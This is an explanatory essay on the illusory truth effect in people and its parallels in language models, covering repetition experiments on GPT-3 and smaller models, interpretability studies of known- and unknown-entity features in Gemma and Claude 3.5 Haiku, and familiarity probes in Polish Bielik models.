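In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of statements in sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared again in later sessions, including the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and a false one that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was founded in 1949). The students gave repeated statements higher ratings than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists have since replicated this illusory truth effect many times. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, cites a meta-analysis that put the effect's average size at about half a standard deviation.

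A person could reason that a statement they have heard before is probably true because more than one source has made it. Begg and colleagues tested whether repeated statements seem truer even without this reasoning. They told people that statements from a male source were true and those from a female source were false, or the reverse. Later, people judged the statements labelled false to be true more often than they did new ones. Anyone who remembered the label had a reason to reject the statement, so remembering support for it can't be the whole explanation.

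Researchers can also make statements easier to process without repeating them. Reber and Schwarz showed sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out more or less from the background, and people judged the more legible ones to be true more often. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh compared rhyming proverbs such as "Birds of a feather flock together" with versions that didn't rhyme, such as one ending in "conjointly", and people found the rhyming proverbs truer, although neither colour nor rhyme is evidence for what a sentence claims.

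#### When people know better

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a falsehood raised people's ratings of its truth even when it contradicted facts they knew. The falsehoods included the claim that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots, and a separate test showed which facts each person knew. The higher ratings don't mean that people came to believe the falsehoods, because a rating can rise from "definitely false" to "probably false" without crossing the middle of the scale.

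Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, measured the effect in 1,000 people recruited online. Each person rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, and then rated another 32, half of which they had already seen. The statements ranged from "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" to "Spiders have exactly six legs". Griffin and colleagues modelled the average rating of a statement after exposure, r′, from its rating without exposure, r:

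$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt}\times(r - 3.5)$$

The midpoint of the six-point scale is 3.5. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 and the tilt was −0.15, so a statement that people would otherwise rate at 2 rose by about half a point, while one they would rate at 5 hardly changed. Previous exposure had no significant effect on ratings of interest, importance or sentiment, so the feeling of ease evidently didn't raise every kind of rating.

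The effect on truth also disappeared when people had rated the same statement for truth in the first phase. The students in the 1977 study still showed the effect, even though they rated truth every time. The delay may explain the difference, because Griffin's participants finished within minutes and could remember their earlier ratings, but few people would remember them after two weeks.

### Why trusting fluency can be reasonable

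Reber and Unkelbach defend the use of fluency as a cue to truth. They observe that encountering a statement makes it easier to process the next time, and that people use this ease to judge truth when they have nothing better. They argue that if most of the statements people encounter are true, the ones that feel easy will mostly be true as well, and that a habit that produces more true beliefs than false ones is justified. This last step comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, whether or not the person knows why the process works.

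Bayes' rule shows what the argument needs:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent})=\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})+P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

Each row below describes 200 statements, 100 true and 100 false, so the probability that a statement is true is 50% before considering fluency. In every row, 60 of the true statements feel fluent, and only the number of false statements that feel fluent changes.

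| Fluent true statements | Fluent false statements | Chance of truth if fluent | Chance of truth if not fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 67% | 36% |
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 46% | 57% |

Fluency is evidence of truth only when true statements feel fluent more often than false ones. Trusting fluency makes a person more accurate in the first row, but slightly worse than a coin toss in the last row, where they would do better to trust the statements that feel difficult. Fluency feels the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the feeling which environment they are in.

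Reber and Unkelbach instead consider only statements a person has already encountered, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, and the probability that a fluent statement is true equals the share of those statements that are true. If that share is 90%, a person who believes fluent statements will be right 90% of the time.

But under this assumption fluency can't distinguish true from false among the statements a person has encountered, as in the middle row of the table. It helps only by separating statements people have encountered from ones they haven't. A reviewer of their paper showed why this limit matters by considering every possible statement. If one statement in a thousand is true, and a third of true statements feel fluent compared with one in a thousand false ones, then a fluent statement has a 25% chance of being true.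 Fluency is very strong evidence here, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 25%, but the statement is still probably false.

#### Are most familiar statements true?

We have several reasons to expect true statements to be easier to process than false ones in everyday life. A pyramid has only one true height, so people who measure it and report what they find will repeat that figure more often than any of the countless false ones. Most speakers say what they believe. True statements also fit together, and coherent information is easier to process.

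However, the evidence that most statements people encounter are true is weak. Reber and Unkelbach cite studies of encyclopedias, including one that found errors in fewer than 2% of cases on both Wikipedia and a professional cancer database, but those sources employ or attract people who correct mistakes. The argument from the pyramid also fails when everyone repeats the same false figure, as happens with slogans and popular myths. People find sums they know to be correct easier to read than sums they know to be wrong, but this ease comes from what they believe, so it can't correct a false belief.

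Exposure can also depend on what the media consider worth reporting. In one study of perceived risks, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the media covered homicide far more. Someone who judged causes of death by how easily examples came to mind would wrongly rank homicide as the more common.

A related cue, recognition, works better for judging the size of cities. German students were more accurate than American students at judging whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. The Germans had often heard only of San Diego, while the Americans knew both cities. Foreign newspapers mention larger cities more often, so recognizing a city is evidence that it is large. People can also ignore recognition when they know it has another cause. For example, they don't conclude that Chernobyl is large, because they know it is famous for its nuclear accident.

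#### Learning the opposite rule

If people trust fluency because fluent statements have tended to be true in their experience, different experience should teach them to distrust it. Unkelbach (2007) tested this by first showing people statements they could easily recognise as true or false. For one group, all the true statements were easy to read against the background and all the false ones were hard to read, and for another group this was reversed. Both groups then judged whether obscure statements were true, such as one about how cactuses reproduce.

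The first group judged easy statements to be true more often, while the second judged difficult ones to be true more often. The reversal carried over from colour to repetition, so people who had learned that legible statements were false later distrusted repeated ones. In related experiments by Skurnik and colleagues, people who believed that most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood.

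Garcia-Marques et al. contrast this learning account with one in which people mistake the source of a feeling of familiarity. If the second account is right, people should stop making the mistake once they realise where the feeling comes from. Unkelbach's reversal favours the learning account, because confusion about the source alone would not lead people to treat repetition as evidence of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true, and presents this as support for an account based on the environment.

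People in Unkelbach's experiment relearned the rule because they already knew which of the practice statements were true. Readers of rumours seldom get such clear feedback. The result shows that people can relearn the rule, but not that they will whenever their environment changes.

People may rely too little on fluency even where most repeated statements are true. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged 58.7% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of the repeated statements in ordinary life are true and people accept 60% of them, regardless of whether they are true, they are right only 58% of the time. Accepting them all would make them right 90% of the time. In the experiment, half the statements were false, so by design repetition gave no information about truth. Reber and Unkelbach object that psychologists have often called relying on fluency an error because of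 experiments like this, which remove the connection between repetition and truth that might make fluency useful.

### Easier tasks and better answers in language models

A language model's training text corresponds to a person's environment. If the text states a fact correctly far more often than it states any one alternative, the correct answer should usually be easier for the model to produce. This fluency may affect the model's accuracy, its confidence or both.

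Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, compared different instructions for the same task and found that models were generally more accurate when the instructions had lower perplexity. This helps an engineer choose a prompt, but it is of little use in deciding whether to believe an answer, because the task and the correct answers stay the same when the wording changes.

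The frequency of the answer can also matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. The decoding rule is equally clear whatever the sentence means, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the correct output was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of similar difficulty. For example, they were better at shifting every letter by 13 places, a familiar joke code on the internet, than at shifting by an unusual number. The same research group later found that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, did much better overall but still showed traces of both effects.

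These results do not show that the models were overconfident. If GPT-4 had given 51% confidence to its answers on likely sentences and 13% on unlikely ones, its confidence would have followed frequency and been perfectly calibrated. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar material makes familiarity a better guide to correctness. Familiarity is misleading when a model replaces an unusual sentence with a more ordinary one. Among such cases, the most fluent output is likely to be wrong, as easy-to-process statements were for Unkelbach's second group.

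#### Believable conclusions

Logic puzzles can separate believability from correctness more cleanly, because a valid argument can have a false conclusion. For example, the premises "All students read" and "Some people who read also write essays" don't imply that some students write essays, since the readers who write essays might all be non-students. The argument is invalid, but its conclusion is believable. People reject the same form of argument much more readily when the second premise is "Some people who read are professors" and the conclusion is "Some students are professors." In one earlier experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

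In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written puzzles of this sort to people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all the models judged arguments more accurately when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. Both erred mainly by calling arguments valid because their conclusions were believable. Arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even among puzzles of the same type.

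Lampinen and colleagues also used a much easier task. After "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Only the second follows, but it contradicts what everyone knows. Neither the people nor the models were significantly less accurate on such sentences, but the researchers report that believable content did affect the models' confidence.

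Unlike the syllogisms, that finding separates confidence from accuracy, so it bears directly on whether confidence follows familiarity. However, accuracy was close to perfect, so small differences would be hard to detect, and the models may have been somewhat less reliable on the unbelievable sentences. Believable content is also not quite the same as fluent wording. "Seas are bigger than puddles" may be an unusual sentence even though everyone believes it.

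### Repeating statements to a language model

Griffin and colleagues also gave their statements to GPT-3, simulating 1,000 participants. They first asked the model to rate a set of statements, then asked it to rate a second set, half of which came from the first. The model kept no memory between prompts, so the second prompt included the first set of statements and the model's ratings of them.

GPT-3 showed the same pattern as people. Its offset for truth was larger, at 0.54 compared with 0.26 for people, but also much more uncertain. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment showed no significant offset, and having previously rated a statement for truth made no difference. GPT-3 still sometimes disagreed with people about individual statements. Without previous exposure, people gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it the maximum, 6.0.

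In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) repeated the test with the same 100 statements on newer, fairly small models. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, while the other posts appeared only once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table gives the difference between repeated and new statements, estimated from about 336,000 ratings.

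| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Repeating statements raised their truth ratings by about a point in two models and slightly in a third. The small change for GPT-5-nano was not statistically significant. Bouleimen and colleagues say that only Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect comparable to GPT-3's, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, which suggests repetition made it rate the statements higher in general.

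Gemma and Qwen differ less sharply than these labels suggest. Gemma's ratings of sentiment and importance also rose considerably, whereas people's ratings on those scales didn't change significantly in Griffin's experiment. Gemma's truth ratings rose only about 0.3 points more than its sentiment ratings, and the rest of the truth increase could come from a general response to repeated posts.

Fluency may not have caused the increases, either. The models could comment on or share the repeated post each time they saw it, and their comments stayed in the context. A model that had shared a post four times might rate it as true to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour. A model playing a social media user might also imitate how such users respond to repeated claims. Whatever the cause, the surrounding simulation accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, nearly as much as the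 statements themselves.

An experiment could test these explanations by placing the repeated statement in the prompt as neutral text, with no role or comments. If fluency causes the increase, making the statement more predictable in some other way should also raise its rating, as better contrast and rhyme raised people's ratings.

#### From rated truth to confidence

A model's truth rating of someone else's statement differs from its confidence in its own answer, but P(True) is also a truth rating. If repetition raises such ratings for any statement, it could also raise P(True) for an answer the model has just repeated several times in a long conversation. Researchers could test this by asking a question, repeating the model's answer in the prompt without adding evidence, and then asking for its confidence. A rise would be a clear case of fluency affecting confidence, since the answer and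 its correctness would be unchanged.

Earlier experiments on repeated falsehoods have had mixed results. Bouleimen and colleagues report that Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) found that repeating incorrect information to a model increased its uncertainty and could change answers that had been correct. Llama-2-13B lost accuracy quickly, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were resistant. When a repeated falsehood contradicts what a model has learned, the falsehood is familiar from repetition and the learned answer is familiar from training, so greater uncertainty may be the sensible response. The illusory truth experiments differ in that they mostly used statements that people had no firm opinion about.

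Repetition in the training text is harder to study, because researchers can't usually add a statement and retrain the model. *CogBias* asserts that models can become highly confident in errors they have often seen, but relies on earlier work for this claim. The most direct evidence is still Ni and colleagues' finding that models were more confident in a wrong performer when the performer and the song appeared together in more documents.

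If a song and a performer often appear together in the training text, that association can be a good cue for answering ordinary questions about the song, because text that mentions both is often about that performer's song. The cue is misleading when the text repeatedly connects the song with someone who recorded a famous cover or appeared on the same album. The association makes the answer easy to produce in both cases, so the model would need other information to lower its confidence only when the cue is misleading.

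## Recognising a name and knowing the facts about it

Researchers have found features inside language models that respond to whether the model recognises a name. These features affect whether the model answers or declines. But a model can recognise a singer's name without having learned what the singer recorded.

### Splitting activations into features

A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

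It turns the list of activations x at one token into a much longer list of feature activations $a_j$, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction $d_j$, a fixed list of numbers as long as x. The autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features and a constant b:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing its input accurately and penalises the number of active features. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. They infer each feature's meaning afterwards from the texts that activate it, so a label such as "unknown name" is an interpretation.

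They can test the label by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

If the label is right, the model's output should change in the way it suggests.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

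They then read the features at the last token of each name and calculated how often each feature was active on known and on unknown names. A feature's score was the difference between the two rates, so one active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 for players. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, to find ones that distinguished known from unknown names in all four. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

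One of these features was active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on "Michael Joordan", a made-up player called Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". It was also active on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", although both words are ordinary English. These features therefore seem to depend on how familiar the whole name is, whereas people's feeling of knowing in the arithmetic experiment depended on how familiar the parts were.

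Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and changing the weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction reduced them much more. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the known-name feature was raised. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline a question about a famous player.

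The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, so chat training probably connected an existing signal of unfamiliarity to refusals. But the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments also added vectors about twice the size of the original activations, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they do in ordinary use.

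The same features affect recall. In these models, later attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, move facts from the end of the name to where the answer begins. Those heads attended more to known names than to unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature lowered their attention even for known names.

The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, the model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names, although the signal of unfamiliarity was present. Steering shifted these answers only a little.

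The researchers sorted the names in a way that makes the separation look cleaner than it would be in practice. They left out names for which the model knew one fact but missed others, and these are good examples of recognition without knowledge. Some similar cases must remain in the known group, because two right answers were enough for a name to count as known, but the experiment didn't test whether the features could be used to predict which further answers would be wrong.

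### A default refusal and what suppresses it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for Haiku's neurons, and recorded which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. They then raised or suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself to check whether its output changed as expected.

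When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". The researchers explain the difference as follows:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is therefore the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
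3. The mention of sport activates features that favour naming a sport. For Batkin, the features that favour declining outweigh them.
4. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, so Haiku answers.

The default depends on the conversation format. When Haiku only had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball".

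Raising the known-answer features in the Batkin conversation made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan conversation sometimes made it answer with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

#### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

The same mechanism can fail without any steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named the AlexNet paper, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without steering, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

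An example with invented numbers shows why this error is hard to avoid. Suppose the model's tendency to decline is 5 − 10k, where k is the strength of the known-entity features, and the model declines whenever this value is above zero.

| Name | k | 5 − 10k | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 5 | declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | 0.6 | −1 | answers |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | −5 | answers |

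If k depends only on the name, k is the same whether the user asks for Karpathy's field, which Haiku knows, or for one of his papers. Making Haiku more cautious would stop it from naming a wrong paper, but would also stop it from giving the right answer about his field. Haiku needs a signal about the particular fact in order to answer one question and decline the other.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is more troubling, because Haiku evidently connected him with deep learning and used the connection to produce a plausible title. A model can therefore make this error even when it knows a fair amount about the person.

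#### Limits of the method

The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as existence proofs and a biased sample, since they chose the cases that worked. The replacement model also copies Haiku imperfectly, and the method does not explain why attention heads attend where they do.

In the experiments on names, the changes needed to alter Haiku's answers were also large compared with the features' normal activity, and raising the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They are also unsure whether this mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, because the model may only be guessing from how familiar the name is. They expected more advanced models to have more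 sophisticated mechanisms, and Haiku is now two years old.

### Lewandowski and Lewandowicz

The Karpathy example is a single prompt. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared familiarity and correctness over many names, using four models from the Polish Bielik family with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model was given 504 questions, covering 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names for each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For people, the question was "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence", in Polish. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names were in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz".

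Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. One measure, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), shows how far a few neurons dominate a layer:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i. If four neurons are equally active, the result is 0.25. If one of them has 70% of the squared activity and the others have 10% each, it is 0.52. The second measure was the entropy of the same shares, which is higher when activity is more spread out. Both measure dispersion, and neither requires training a probe.

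Brzezinka expected activity to be concentrated for familiar names and more dispersed for invented ones, but Jin and colleagues found sparser states on harder inputs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different parts of the network and a separation in either direction counts as a success in the Bielik AUROCs.

The table gives the best dispersion result for athletes, with AUROCs for three comparisons between groups of names. The last column shows how many famous athletes the model described correctly in all five sampled answers, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8.

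| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Famous athletes described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 33 of 42 |

These AUROCs are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of many layers. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for the first comparison and picked the best layer again, one run in twenty still reached about 0.70. The values in the first two columns are far above that. The second column is better evidence that dispersion reflects familiarity, because every name in it is real, so odd spelling can't explain the difference. Results for cities, writers and musicians were similar, at 0.95 to 1.00 for famous against invented names.

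Even the smallest model separated famous from unfamiliar athletes almost perfectly, yet it reliably described only 6 of the 42 famous ones. Under a stricter judging prompt, which also counted cut-off answers as wrong, the four models got 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes right. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are separate and grow differently with model size.

#### Right and wrong answers about famous people

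Dispersion did much worse at separating famous athletes whom a model described correctly from those it got wrong. For the 11B model, its best AUROC was 0.68, about the same as the 0.70 from the entropy of the first answer token. A probe reached 0.93, but the model got only nine of the 42 athletes wrong. Brzezinka varied how many of the five answers had to be right for an athlete to count as correct, and eight of these comparisons had at least eight athletes on each side. Probe AUROCs in those eight ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and three were no better than with shuffled labels.

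Small Bielik models correctly identified famous athletes but added false achievements, such as a world championship that Robert Lewandowski never won. Suppose a model describes him five times, and two answers include the championship. All five answers follow the same question, so the activations at the question's last token are identical, and no signal read there can separate the three right answers from the two wrong ones. At best, the signal can indicate that about 60% will be right, and to do that it must reflect what the model knows about his titles, not just how familiar his name is.

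Roman Lewandowicz doesn't exist, so a familiarity signal would be enough to show that the model has no facts about him. But the Bielik models hardly ever refused or hedged in response to such a signal. Of 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, two were refusals and one was hedged.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't rule them out. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times when asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Whether a model uses its familiarity signal apparently depends on how its developers trained it.

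#### Does output consistency do better?

Brzezinka also tested semantic entropy, which measures output consistency by grouping sampled answers by meaning and then calculating how spread out they are. It did worse than dispersion at separating famous from invented athletes, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83. It reached AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 at separating right from wrong answers in the three larger models, and Brzezinka concludes that it succeeds at this second task, where dispersion fails.

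However, the two methods were tested on different sets of athletes. Dispersion was used to separate right from wrong answers among the 42 famous athletes, while semantic entropy was scored on all 126, including the 84 obscure and invented ones. Under the strict judge, the 11B model was fully correct about 19 athletes, all of them famous, and wrong about the other 107. A score based only on whether an athlete was famous would rank each of the 19 above the 84 unfamiliar athletes and level with the other 23 famous ones. Its AUROC would be (84 + 11.5) / 107, or 0.89, slightly higher than semantic entropy's 0.87. For the 4.5B and 7B models, it would be 0.84 and 0.86, also higher than semantic entropy's. These results therefore don't show that consistency can detect a false claim about a famous athlete such as Lewandowski.

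### How familiar a name is

Comparing famous names with invented ones can't show whether the signal also separates fairly famous names from very famous ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish names, divided into ten equal groups by their Polish Wikipedia page views over a year. Probes in twelve models learned to separate the most viewed names from the invented ones. Brzezinka then checked whether the probes' scores for real names rose with page views.

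| Models | Polish training | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (four sizes) | built mainly for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (three sizes) | further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (two sizes) | one of many languages | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (three sizes) | one of many languages | −0.01 to 0.11 |

The PLLuM models come closest to an experiment on exposure, because their developers built them by training existing models further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in the base model Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in its PLLuM counterpart. Size made less difference, since Qwen3-14B reached only 0.11.

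A name can be very popular in Poland and still be rare in the training text of a multilingual model. The weak correlations for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may therefore mean either that page views are a poor measure of how often a name appeared in those models' training text, or that the models' familiarity signals are coarse.

Brzezinka also ran a steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B, the only larger model tested that refused to answer. She computed a familiarity direction from the difference between the model's average activations for famous and unfamiliar athletes. Shifting the activations for famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Shifting those for obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" cut refusals from 73% to zero, and the model then made up a biography for each one. Random shifts of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into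 nonsense.

This confirms in a newer model what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. However, the experiment used only 42 athletes per group, the same ones Brzezinka had used to compute the direction. Brzezinka also kept applying the push at every token of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that it normally does so in Gemma.

Besides familiarity, the kind of name also affects refusals. In the larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but 3% on cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. A refusal from this model is therefore poor evidence of how familiar a name is, unless one also knows what kind of name it is.

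### Why popularity predicts accuracy

Two older findings explain why familiarity works as well as it does. Mallen and colleagues (2023), who created the PopQA questions, found that models answer more accurately when the person or thing a question is about is more popular. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models struggle to learn a fact unless many documents in their training data support it.

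Recognising a name should require less text than learning a particular fact. Suppose a model recognises a person after ten documents that mention them, and learns their birthplace after ten documents that state it. If one in twenty documents that mention a person gives their birthplace, the model needs about 200 documents to learn it. The model will then recognise anyone who appears in between 10 and 200 documents, but won't know where they were born. Real models don't learn at such sharp thresholds, but the example shows why a small model can recognise names almost perfectly and still get most of the facts wrong.

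It also shows why popularity predicts accuracy on average. A person who appears in 2,000 documents is past the threshold for the birthplace and probably for many other facts. Some facts about that person will still appear in only a few documents. For example, nearly every article about a footballer mentions his club, but only two or three may name his first coach.

In the study of graded familiarity, the share of correct answers from Bielik's 11B model rose from 6% for the least viewed tenth of names to 68% for the most viewed tenth. Popularity strongly predicts this model's accuracy, but nearly a third of its answers about the most viewed names were still wrong. Accuracy on those names also differed widely between models, with PLLuM-12B getting 43% right and Qwen3-14B only 16%.

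Brzezinka found that the probe's familiarity score still helped to predict errors after accounting for page views and the kind of name, in both Bielik-11B (P = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (P < 0.001). This would be expected if the probe measures the model's own exposure better than page views do, so it isn't clear evidence of a separate signal about correctness. The practical advantage is also uncertain. Brzezinka reports that the probe beat page views at deciding which questions Bielik should answer, but the figures given are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views on a measure where lower is better, which seem to favour page views.

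### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy built on a real association, since he and the paper are both closely connected with deep learning. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) calls errors of this kind associated hallucinations and distinguishes them from unassociated hallucinations, which are detached from the subject. By this distinction, adding a championship to Lewandowski's record would be an associated error, while calling him a chemist would be an unassociated one.

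The paper reports that associated hallucinations look much like correct recall inside the model. For LLaMA, the AUROCs for separating them from correct answers were only about 0.48 to 0.69. Unassociated hallucinations were much easier to separate. One possible reason is that the attention heads Ferrando and colleagues studied carry over whatever the model strongly connects with a name, and so work in much the same way whether or not the connection answers the question.

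A single AUROC for detecting wrong answers depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose a detector separates correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.95 and from associated errors with one of 0.60. If nine in ten errors are unassociated, the overall AUROC is about 0.92. If nine in ten are associated, it is about 0.64. A model that already declines questions about unfamiliar names will probably make fewer unassociated errors, so more of its remaining errors will be associated ones, which the detector is worse at catching.

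#### Answers that the model holds but does not give

A model can also fail to produce an answer that researchers can decode from its activations. The "Tip of the Tongue" paper (2026) examines such cases. In these cases, a known-answer feature would accurately reflect what the model has stored but not what it will output.

A hint, another attempt or more time to reason might bring out an answer that is stored in the model, but none of these will help if the training text never stated the fact. The model then has to look the fact up or decline to answer. Researchers can test for a stored answer by trying to decode it from the model, but this needs careful controls, because a probe trained on the same facts may supply the answer itself.

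If a model has stored a fact but keeps failing to recall it, a score for whether the answer is stored would be high, but a score for whether the next answer will be right should be low. Both scores can also differ from how familiar the person is to the model, since it may have stored the one well-known fact about an otherwise obscure person.

### Evidence of more than familiarity

Several results suggest that models represent information about correctness beyond how familiar a name is. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in chat models whose activations, measured after the question and before the answer, differed between right and wrong answers. They excluded questions that the models refused. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active where information was missing,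 such as in a report that the cause of a fire remained under investigation.

That is consistent with a general signal for "not known", which would be more useful than one tied to names. But the test mixed familiar and unfamiliar names, so the 0.73 could reflect familiarity alone. In the earlier example with 200 questions, a score that reflected only familiarity reached 0.77.

Other studies have predicted correctness from the question alone. Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes on a model's activations for a name to predict how accurately it would answer questions about that name. These probes estimate how much the model knows about someone, not just whether it recognises the name, but they would give a question about Karpathy's field the same score as one about his papers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) used the whole question to predict whether the answer would be right, in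 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Such a probe could in principle give the two Karpathy questions different scores, but it could also do well just by learning which subjects and names are familiar.

The second study of Polish names has the same difficulty. Among real names only, familiarity probes separated mostly wrong from mostly right answers with AUROCs of 0.76 for Bielik-11B, 0.91 for Qwen3-14B and 0.72 for PLLuM-12B. These are good results for a signal available before the model answers. But the real names ranged from very obscure to very famous, so familiarity alone could account for the results, and Qwen3-14B was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 names. Semantic entropy varied less between models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81 across four models, including Gemma-4-12B, whose refusals the judge had often counted as correct.

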